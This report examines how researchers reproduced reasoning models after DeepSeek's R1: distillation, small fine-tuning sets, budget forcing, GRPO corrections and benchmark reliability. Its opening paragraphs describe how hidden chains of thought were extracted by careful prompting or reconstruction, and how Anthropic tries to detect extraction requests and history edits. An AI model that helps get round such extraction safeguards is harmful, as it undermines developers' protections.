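Hiding a model's reasoning did not fully prevent distillation. Huang and colleagues got useful long chains of reasoning from o1 within weeks, although they noted that they had to prompt it carefully because its own reasoning was hidden. Reconstructed reasoning of the kind that Anthropic says DeepSeek requested can be good training text even if it differs from the model's original reasoning. Answers alone have some value too, because developers can check a model's attempts against them in reinforcement learning.

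After R1's release, companies had much less reason to hide their models' chains of thought. DeepSeek showed users R1's chains in full and allowed developers to train on them, so from January 2025 anyone could produce long reasoning traces for the price of running the model. Secrecy could still protect whatever the best closed models did better than R1, but not the general technique. A company with a base model as strong as DeepSeek's could also get traces by repeating the fairly cheap R1-Zero run.

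Anthropic has kept trying to make its own reasoning traces harder to collect. It built tools to detect requests meant to extract a chain of thought, and in October 2026, as CTB with Zhou Zhou reported, it stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that could help them extract reasoning. It also looks for very large numbers of similar requests. That should help against a campaign of millions of exchanges but would help less against a small team, since some teams had found by early 2025 that about a thousand traces were enough for a partial copy.

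## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Between December 2024 and February 2025, several small teams tried to find out how few reasoning traces a student model needs. The best-known projects were STILL-2, Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos, s1 and LIMO. All five fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight assistant from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Sharing a starting model makes their training examples easier to compare, although the teams did not all test their models in the same way.

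### From tree search to imitation

In November 2024 a group at Renmin University of China published a reasoning system built on tree search and a reward model. A month later, in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, the group (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explained why it had changed its mind. It reported that the reward model did not work well outside its own subject, the search was too slow for practical use, and the group had not found a way to improve the model with more training.

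DeepSeek and Alibaba had just released early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-Preview, whose full chains of thought Min and colleagues could read. They guessed that o1 also wrote its reasoning and answer as one text, without a separate search, and that a student model could learn to do the same by imitation.

They fine-tuned Qwen on 3,900 solutions from the two models, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. With 1,100 solutions, it reached 33.3%. Hard problems seemed to matter most, since a version trained without olympiad-level mathematics also scored 33.3%. A version trained only on mathematics scored 46.7% and gained almost 10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

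The group then had its models attempt difficult problems up to 20 times each and added the correct solutions to the 1,100 examples. This raised the AIME score to between 40.0% and 46.7%. The added solutions came from a pool produced by many experimental versions, which had also learned from the teachers, so the result is not a clean test of self-improvement.

### The $450 model

In January 2025 the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Sky-T1*, which describes a model trained on 17,000 examples, mostly mathematics and programming. QwQ-32B-Preview generated the solutions, a program discarded the wrong ones, and GPT-4o mini rewrote the rest in a consistent format. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 processors and cost about $450 at the prices of Lambda, a cloud company.

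Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME and 82.4% on MATH-500, narrowly ahead of the 40.0% and 81.4% that NovaSky listed for o1-preview. OpenAI had reported 44.6% and 85.5% for o1-preview, which would put Sky-T1 behind on both benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 trailed o1-preview by 18 points. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) overstated these results when it reported that Sky-T1 "outshines competitors like OpenAI's o1", since the full o1 had scored 74.4% on AIME.

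NovaSky also found that it needed only a fraction of the data for mathematics. Training on 3,000 to 4,000 of STILL-2's problems produced a score of 43.3%. Adding programming examples lowered it to 36.7%, and adding harder problems in both subjects brought it back up. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed modest gains and often repeated themselves.

### How s1 chose its questions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest training method that would still produce a capable reasoning model. The team, mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old AIME papers, science olympiads, Stanford's doctoral exams in probability, and brain-teasers from job interviews at trading firms. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released in December 2024, to generate a chain of thought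 and an answer for each question.

The team then cut this pool to 1,000 in three stages.

1. **Quality.** It removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. It took 384 of these directly from datasets that it trusted.
2. **Difficulty.** Two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, tried each question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their answers. The team dropped any question that either model solved, leaving 24,496.
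3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long chains of thought, until it had 1,000 questions in 50 subjects.

Muennighoff and colleagues did not require the answers to be right, and their grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. They kept the others because they wanted the student model to learn how to reason through a problem, which a failed attempt can still show.

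s1 tested its selection by training the same model on other sets of examples from the same pool. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference between each set's AIME score and that of s1's set.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Difference on AIME, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 questions | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% | |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% | −40.0 to −10.0 |
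| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% | −13.3 to +20.0 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen questions gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, lower than fine-tuning on s1's set. Using the 1,000 questions with the longest chains also gave a lower score than s1's set, though the confidence interval for that difference just reaches zero. Careful selection therefore seems to help on AIME, but on MATH-500 the scores for all the sets are within three points of each other.

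The comparison with the full pool does not rule out a large gain from more data. Muennighoff and colleagues say that 59 times as much data offers no substantial gain, but their confidence interval includes an improvement of 20 points. The saving in compute is much clearer. Training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, while s1 took about 7 (26 minutes on 16 H100s).

### Budget forcing

s1 writes a marker when it has finished thinking and then gives its answer. Budget forcing controls the length of the thinking by interfering with this marker. To cut the thinking short, a program inserts the marker itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has. To prolong the thinking, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model carries on.

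In one example, s1 counted 2 r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and got 3.

Asking s1 for a certain length worked badly. The model could not count its own tokens, and when the team limited the number of steps, the model wrote longer steps.

A week after releasing s1, the team used R1 to generate new chains of thought for the same 1,000 questions and trained s1.1 on them. The table shows how adding "Wait" affected each model.

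| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, "Wait" twice | 53.3% | 33.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1, "Wait" four times | 56.7% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 58.6% |
| s1.1 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| s1.1, "Wait" twice | 56.7% | 50.0% | 95.4% | 63.6% |

On AIME 2024, the gain from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two more questions answered correctly. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop. Appending "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice did not improve the AIME score, but "Wait" beat them by only one question. Adding "Wait" did not improve s1.1's score on either AIME exam, perhaps because R1's reasoning chains already contained enough checking.

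Muennighoff and colleagues described budget forcing as the first reproduction of OpenAI's graph of accuracy against compute used to answer questions. Their graph does rise, but *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the rise in such graphs comes from cutting the thinking short. A model forced to stop early scores badly, and its score recovers as the limit is relaxed. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, teaches a model to use longer reasoning to go beyond its earlier best. This is a serious objection to the claim about OpenAI's graph, but not to s1's scores.

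### LIMO and the choice of teacher

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. The team, from the Shanghai group behind *O1 Replication Journey*, began with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a small mathematics model could solve, then kept only the ones on which R1 and other reasoning models often failed, which left 817. People and several models, including R1, wrote solutions, and the team chose well-organised ones with frequent checks. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024.

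In a smaller experiment, Ye and colleagues trained on 500 past AIME problems with solutions from R1 and got 51.5%, about 16 points more than with 500 easy problems. Training on 100,000 ordinary solutions without long reasoning, from the NuminaMath collection, lowered the AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. LIMO's advertised improvement of 40.5 points across ten tests is relative to this NuminaMath-trained model. Its average lead over the original Qwen model was 22.9 points.

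Bespoke-Stratos, from the company Bespoke Labs, shows how much the teacher model may matter. Like Sky-T1, it used 17,000 examples, but they came from R1 instead of QwQ, and it scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1 on AIME. It was online by 22 January 2025, two days after R1's release.

| Project | Examples | Teacher | Teacher on AIME 2024 | Student on AIME 2024 | Student on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
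| STILL-2 | 3,900 | R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-Preview | 52.5% and 50.0% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 79.8% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| s1, without "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and others | 79.8% (R1) | 57.1% | 66.7% |

No student caught up with its best teacher on AIME, and none reached o1-preview's 73.3% on GPQA Diamond.

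### What the prices leave out

NovaSky's $450 is the rental cost of one successful training run, at about $3 per processor-hour. At that rate, s1's final run would have cost about $20, although people often call it the "$50" model. The s1 project also checked its method by training on all 59,000 questions, which used far more compute than the final run and would have cost nearly $1,200.

These prices also omit the work of preparing the data. For s1, Gemini answered 59,000 questions, two Qwen models attempted most of them, and Claude marked the results. NovaSky generated and rewrote its examples, and spent time on smaller models that did not work. LIMO screened an enormous pool to get its 817 examples, so the size of the final set is a poor measure of the effort behind it.

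The largest omissions from these prices are the costs of developing the starting model and the teacher. The Allen Institute's base model for Olmo 3, which is the same size as Qwen2.5-32B, took about 1.2 million processor-hours to train, compared with seven for s1. DeepSeek used another 147,000 processor-hours to turn its own base model into R1. A team that can download Qwen and query a reasoning model can still copy the ability at the low prices, but they don't include the cost of developing it.

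All five projects therefore copied existing reasoning models at low cost. Their recipes could not have produced the first reasoning model because, unlike R1-Zero's, they need text from a model that already reasons at length. STILL-2 came closest to an independent discovery when its models learned from their own correct attempts, but they needed a teacher model to get started. Min and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later because they lacked the compute. Budget forcing was new, but it also needed a model that had learned to think at length.

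### How far to trust the scores

AIME has only 30 problems, so luck can change a model's score substantially. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on a single run would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. Real models solve some problems almost every time and others almost never, which reduces the variation, but a difference of one or two problems is still very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

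In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by as much as 8 points. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that even with random sampling turned off, two runs of s1 with identical settings could match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token and end with different answers. Tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations were enough to cause this.

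The projects reported very different AIME 2024 scores for their shared starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 13.3% from Min and colleagues, 16.5% from Ye and colleagues, 16.7% from NovaSky, and 26.7% from Muennighoff and colleagues. The lowest and highest scores are four questions apart, or about 13 points, which is more than s1's 12-point lead over o1-preview. Muennighoff and colleagues describe that lead as "up to 27%" because they measure it as a relative increase, from 44.6% to 56.7%.

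The basic finding that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces improves results still holds, but the ranking of the projects is much less certain. Every project reported a gain of at least seven questions over its own score for Qwen. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested smaller models from several of these projects, the fine-tuning also improved results on AIME 2025.

### Whether more examples help

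For smaller models, larger sets clearly seem to help. These are ten-run averages from Hochlehnert and colleagues for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 52.3% | 39.0% |

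Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 17,000 examples made no clear difference to AIME scores, but models fine-tuned on still larger sets scored much higher. DeepSeek's model also had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

Ye and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on their 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts, the dataset behind OpenThinker. But their OpenThoughts model scored only 80.6% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 88.3% for an OpenThinker model less than a quarter of the size. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring the larger model, so the comparison is weak support for "less is more".

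DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, is a better comparison for s1.1. Muennighoff and colleagues list the student at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one table and 58.3% in another. s1.1 scored 56.7%, far below the first figure but close to the second. On AIME 2025 the two models are about level, with the student at 49.6% and s1.1 at 50.0%. A thousand well-chosen examples may therefore be nearly enough for contest mathematics if the starting model is strong. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B on LIMO's examples, it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024, which suggests that much of the ability came from pretraining.

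Later work on reinforcement learning has used even fewer examples. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which training on a single example did about as well as training on 7,500. They caution that an example's value depends on the model, and that concentrating on the most useful examples may leave a model weaker on rare kinds of problem.

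## Open reproductions of the reinforcement learning

The cheap copies all relied on a teacher model, so they did not show whether outsiders could repeat the training that produced R1-Zero. Few could afford to train a model with 671 billion parameters. The practical target was DeepSeek's smaller experiment, in which reinforcement learning alone brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Alibaba had released that base model, so others could start from it too.

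### A number puzzle for $30

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was one of the earliest and smallest reproductions. It trained a model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 46, one solution is 25 + 7 × 3. A program can check any proposed solution by doing the arithmetic. The project was online by 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, and its sample commands train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two processors.

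The team put the cost at under $30. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported this as a claim to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot, which greatly overstates the result, because the model was less than a two-hundredth of R1-Zero's size and had learned only one puzzle. But the experiment did suggest that the basic method works without DeepSeek's code and at a cost a student could afford.

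### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the method depends on the base model. It ran GRPO on ten models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using about 8,000 school and contest mathematics problems for each and rewarding only correct answers. The table shows six of the ten, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts.

| Base model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
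|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 4.2% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6% | 70.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% | 82.4% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

All ten models improved on MATH-500, but only the stronger ones improved much on AIME. Qwen2.5-32B scored 20 points below DeepSeek's result with the same base model.

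Zeng and colleagues also found several choices that made the training less effective. DeepSeek had rewarded R1-Zero for following a format, but a weak base model often finds the right answer and presents it in the wrong format. A strict format reward then discourages the model from exploring and lowers its final score. Training also suffers when the questions are too easy or too hard for the model. Fine-tuning first on conventional worked solutions improved the model quickly but left it with a lower score after reinforcement learning.

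Longer answers were an unreliable sign of progress. Mistral-7B's answers grew longer, but many hit the length limit and turned out to be incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

### Projects that started from DeepSeek's models

Luo, Tan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to one of DeepSeek's distilled models, a step DeepSeek had left to others. In their project, DeepScaleR, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 40,000 problems, according to the project's model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*. They went from eight A100 processors to 32 as they raised the limit on answer length to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens.

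The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Luo and colleagues claimed to have surpassed o1-preview, although OpenAI had reported 44.6% for that model. The 14-point gain is impressive for a model this size, but it doesn't show that outsiders could repeat R1-Zero, because the model had already learned to reason from 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a broader project called Open-R1. According to SourcePulse's *open-r1 by huggingface*, it aimed to distil a dataset from R1, repeat the reinforcement learning, and then repeat the whole sequence from base model to finished reasoning model. After a week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update reported that the team could reproduce DeepSeek's MATH-500 scores, which verified the published model but not the training. The project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), later announced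 that models trained on its dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled ones, a success for the first part of the plan, distillation. About a year after the project began, the index ecosyste.ms still described it as "a work in progress" and showed no changes to the code for seven months.

### Why plain GRPO fell short

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. Other groups had had similar problems, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had omitted important details.

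On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a corrected version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for R1. Their model scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, and they released the training code and data. They added the corrections one at a time.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Gain, in points |
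|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Leaving cut-off answers out of training | 36% | 6 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| Gradual penalty for over-long answers | 41% | 3 |
| Token-level averaging | 42% | 1 |
| Dropping questions that are all right or all wrong | 50% | 8 |

Each score is an average over 32 attempts, which removes much of the luck in answering. But each gain depends on the corrections already in place, so a different order could have divided the 20 points differently. The smaller gains amount to less than one AIME question each. Yu and colleagues also warn that minor changes in data or settings can grow into large differences by the end of a run, so the total gain is better evidence than the gain in any single row.

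The training program cut off answers at a fixed length and, by default, gave the truncated answers the reward for a wrong answer. A sound solution that needed a few hundred more tokens therefore counted as a failure. Leaving truncated answers out of the calculation removed this false signal.

Yu and colleagues then added a gradual length penalty to teach the model to finish in time. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, where the program stops the model. A correct answer normally earns a reward of 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

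With the usual ε of 0.2, the upper clipping limit lets a token's probability rise by 20% before the clip applies. This doesn't constrain a token with a probability of 0.9, since a 20% increase would take it to 1.08, above the maximum of 1. But a token with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. The limit therefore restricts rare choices, such as an unusual next step in a proof, much more than common ones.

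In the plain GRPO run, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell quickly. The answers to some questions became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. DeepSeek had loosened the limit much further for part of R1's training but published that setting only in the later version of its paper.

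**Token-level averaging.** Write ℓᵢₜ for the clipped term of the t-th token in answer i, and |oᵢ| for the number of tokens in that answer. The two methods combine these terms differently:

GRPO: (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

DAPO: (1 / Σᵢ |oᵢ|) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

GRPO gives every answer the same total weight. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer one counts a tenth as much. The model then learns little from a good long solution, and a long answer full of repetition gets only a mild correction per token. DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight. This change added only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because training became more stable.

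**Dropping unanimous questions.** As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly in all 16 attempts, and under GRPO it learns nothing from them. If 200 of the 512 questions in a batch are unanimous, for example, only 312 contribute to training. DAPO discards unanimous questions and draws new ones until the batch is full. Generating the extra answers adds relatively little time, because the processors already spend much of each round waiting for the longest answers to finish.

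Yu and colleagues made two more changes, whose effects the table does not show. They removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which DeepSeek had already made very small. They also had a language model rewrite the 17,000 training problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the rewritten problem gives the form k − m√n, and the solver must find k + m + n, which is 19. This prevents the checking program from misreading a formula and rejecting a correct answer.

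### A different route to the same score

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.1% with the same base model and none of DAPO's special techniques. The team, from the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used PPO, an older algorithm with a value model, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They released their code, data and models.

λ was the important setting, as in DeepSeek's own comparison of PPO and GRPO. Training was steady at 1.0 but unstable at 0.95, where the final reward's influence fades for earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues also found that penalizing drift slowed training and lowered the scores.

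DAPO's corrections are therefore one of several solutions. Hu and colleagues avoided some of the same problems in other ways. They updated the model only once per batch of answers, so the current and old models were nearly identical and clipping had almost no effect. Before training, they removed questions that a model always failed or solved too easily. Their dataset had 129,000 questions in mathematics and reasoning. In a smaller test, training on only the 7,500 MATH problems soon stopped helping. In the last 100 steps, they concentrated on about 13,000 questions that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts.

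These are the results from the shared base model.

| Run | Algorithm | Training questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO | 8,000 | 27.2% |
| DAPO's starting point | GRPO | 17,000 | 30% |
| DeepSeek | GRPO | number not given | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Corrected GRPO | 17,000 | 50% |

The top three are within one question of each other. Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored half a point higher than DeepSeek on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, so it is fair to call the results equal.

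Hu and colleagues advertise "a tenth of the training steps", but their steps were much larger than DeepSeek's. Each used 128 questions with 64 answers per question, so 1,200 steps required about 9.8 million answers, compared with a little over five million for DeepSeek's run. DAPO's claim to need half the steps is more meaningful because, like DeepSeek, it used 512 answers per update. This implies roughly 2.6 million answers, not counting those it discarded. Neither team reported processor-hours, so the costs of their runs remain unclear.

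### Two biases in the GRPO formula

Four days after DAPO, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that GRPO's formula contains two mistakes. The first is the division by answer length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.00116 when the answer is 500 tokens long, but only −0.000116 when it is 5,000 tokens long. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. Right answers get more reinforcement per token when they are shorter.

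DeepSeek treated R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but the formula itself could have produced some of that growth. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open implementations of PPO, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, so reproductions that showed longer answers do not independently confirm DeepSeek's interpretation.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one question has 1 right answer out of 16 and another has 8, the total size of the advantages on the first is 23% of that on the second without the division, and 48% with it. The division therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of the very hard question, and it does the same for a very easy one.

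*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the stronger claim that the advantages are larger on such questions than on evenly split ones. That is true only of the rare answer, since the other 15 get very small advantages.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with the original on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO's answers levelled off in length, and its wrong answers were much shorter, which saved computation. The two methods reached about the same accuracy in mathematics.

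Other researchers disagree about the size of the length bias. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to longer output. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) contends that the effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers largely balance each other within a step, but serious in a later variant called GSPO. Both could be right, because the balance depends on the model's accuracy. Training encourages longer output more in a model that is mostly wrong than in one that is mostly right.

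Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Qwen in 27 hours on eight A100 processors and reported 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. Zeng and colleagues' version of the same model scored 40.0% on a single attempt but 24.0% averaged over 32, so luck may account for a good deal of the 43.3%.

### Raising the ceiling or only learning faster

By the summer of 2025, researchers had proposed many corrections but had little idea which would matter in a large run. In October, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study carried out mainly at Meta to find out which did. It used over 400,000 processor-hours, about four times as many as R1-Zero, and ran on newer chips. Most of the tests used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems.

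They described each training run with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R(C) is the model's accuracy on problems held out of training. R₀ is its accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling its accuracy approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. When compute reaches three times C_mid, a model has made 90% of its possible gain if B is 2 and about 87% if B is 1.77. Neither model will pass A, so a change that raises A is worth more in a long training run than one that raises B.

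Several changes to a GRPO-like recipe raised the performance ceiling, A. The clearest gain came from using 32-bit precision for the model's final layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision helps because the software that writes the answers and the software that trains on them round differently. Their token probabilities therefore differ slightly, which distorts the ratio ρ at the centre of the method. Replacing DAPO's clipping with CISPO, a method from MiniMax, also raised the ceiling. Under DAPO, a token stops contributing to training once the clip applies, whereas CISPO only caps the token's weight, so the model still learns from it.

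Other changes mostly affected training speed. Generating new answers during training, instead of alternating between the two, brought the model to nearly the same maximum performance much sooner. Results were similar whether rewards were divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all, so the difficulty bias, though mathematically real, made little practical difference here.

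However, whether a choice raises the ceiling or mainly affects speed depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. Most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's objective lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. The higher precision, which had helped greatly in the original recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in ScaleRL, though it still helped a larger model.

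Scale had a more consistent effect. Increasing the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the performance ceiling, as did using larger batches. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But longer answers and larger batches both slowed learning at first, so a team limited to short runs may pick the worse option. Fitting a curve to early results reduces this risk. In the longest run, of 100,000 processor-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

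### What the R1 paper had left out

The first version of the R1 paper gave enough detail for others to reproduce the improvement from reinforcement learning, but not to match DeepSeek's score. Yu and colleagues' base model started near 0% on AIME, and plain GRPO raised it to 30%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. The remaining gap depended on details such as the clipping limit, how cut-off answers were treated, which questions were selected and how reliable the checking program was. None of these is a new principle, but a developer who gets them wrong wastes weeks and a lot of compute on runs that stall.

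DeepSeek's omissions may not explain the whole gap. Yu and colleagues used only mathematics problems, while DeepSeek also used programming and science. DeepSeek may also have solved the same difficulties in another way, and Open-Reasoner-Zero shows that at least one other way existed.

Outsiders reproduced the basic effect on a puzzle within four days and matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result within eight weeks. The teams that matched it had company backing, so eight weeks is a poor estimate of how long an ordinary university group would have needed with only the paper. After March 2025, such a group could download working code and data. A systematic account of which choices matter at large scale took about nine months and more compute than training R1-Zero.

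None of these projects tried to reproduce R1-Zero at its full size, for which DeepSeek had reported a score of 77.9% on AIME. *Ring-Zero*, which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model, appeared in July 2026, a year and a half after R1.

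## How much of the ability was already in the base model

In the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 but not Llama-3.1-8B's. The two models are about the same size and both scored near zero before this training, so the difference probably comes from what each had already learned.

One account of the training is that the base model already learned to reason at length during pretraining but rarely does so, and reinforcement learning makes it routine. The other is that reinforcement learning builds abilities the base model did not have.

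How hard a reasoning model is to replicate depends partly on how much of the ability was already in the base model. If most of it was, anyone who downloads a strong base model can get the rest with fairly little further training. If more of it comes from the training run, a team trying to replicate the model needs both the training recipe and the compute to carry it out.

### Testing a model with many attempts

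A single attempt cannot separate the two accounts, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually appear unable to solve it if tested once. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

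In practice nobody knows p, so the tester draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them right, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

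### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models from the open reproductions, including SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO, with their base models. They gave each pair the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

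On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can get some right by guessing. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that looked guessable and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had answered seven of these. Leaving out one unclear case, five of the other six had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. Programming is a better check because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. In one block of about 50 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

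Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |
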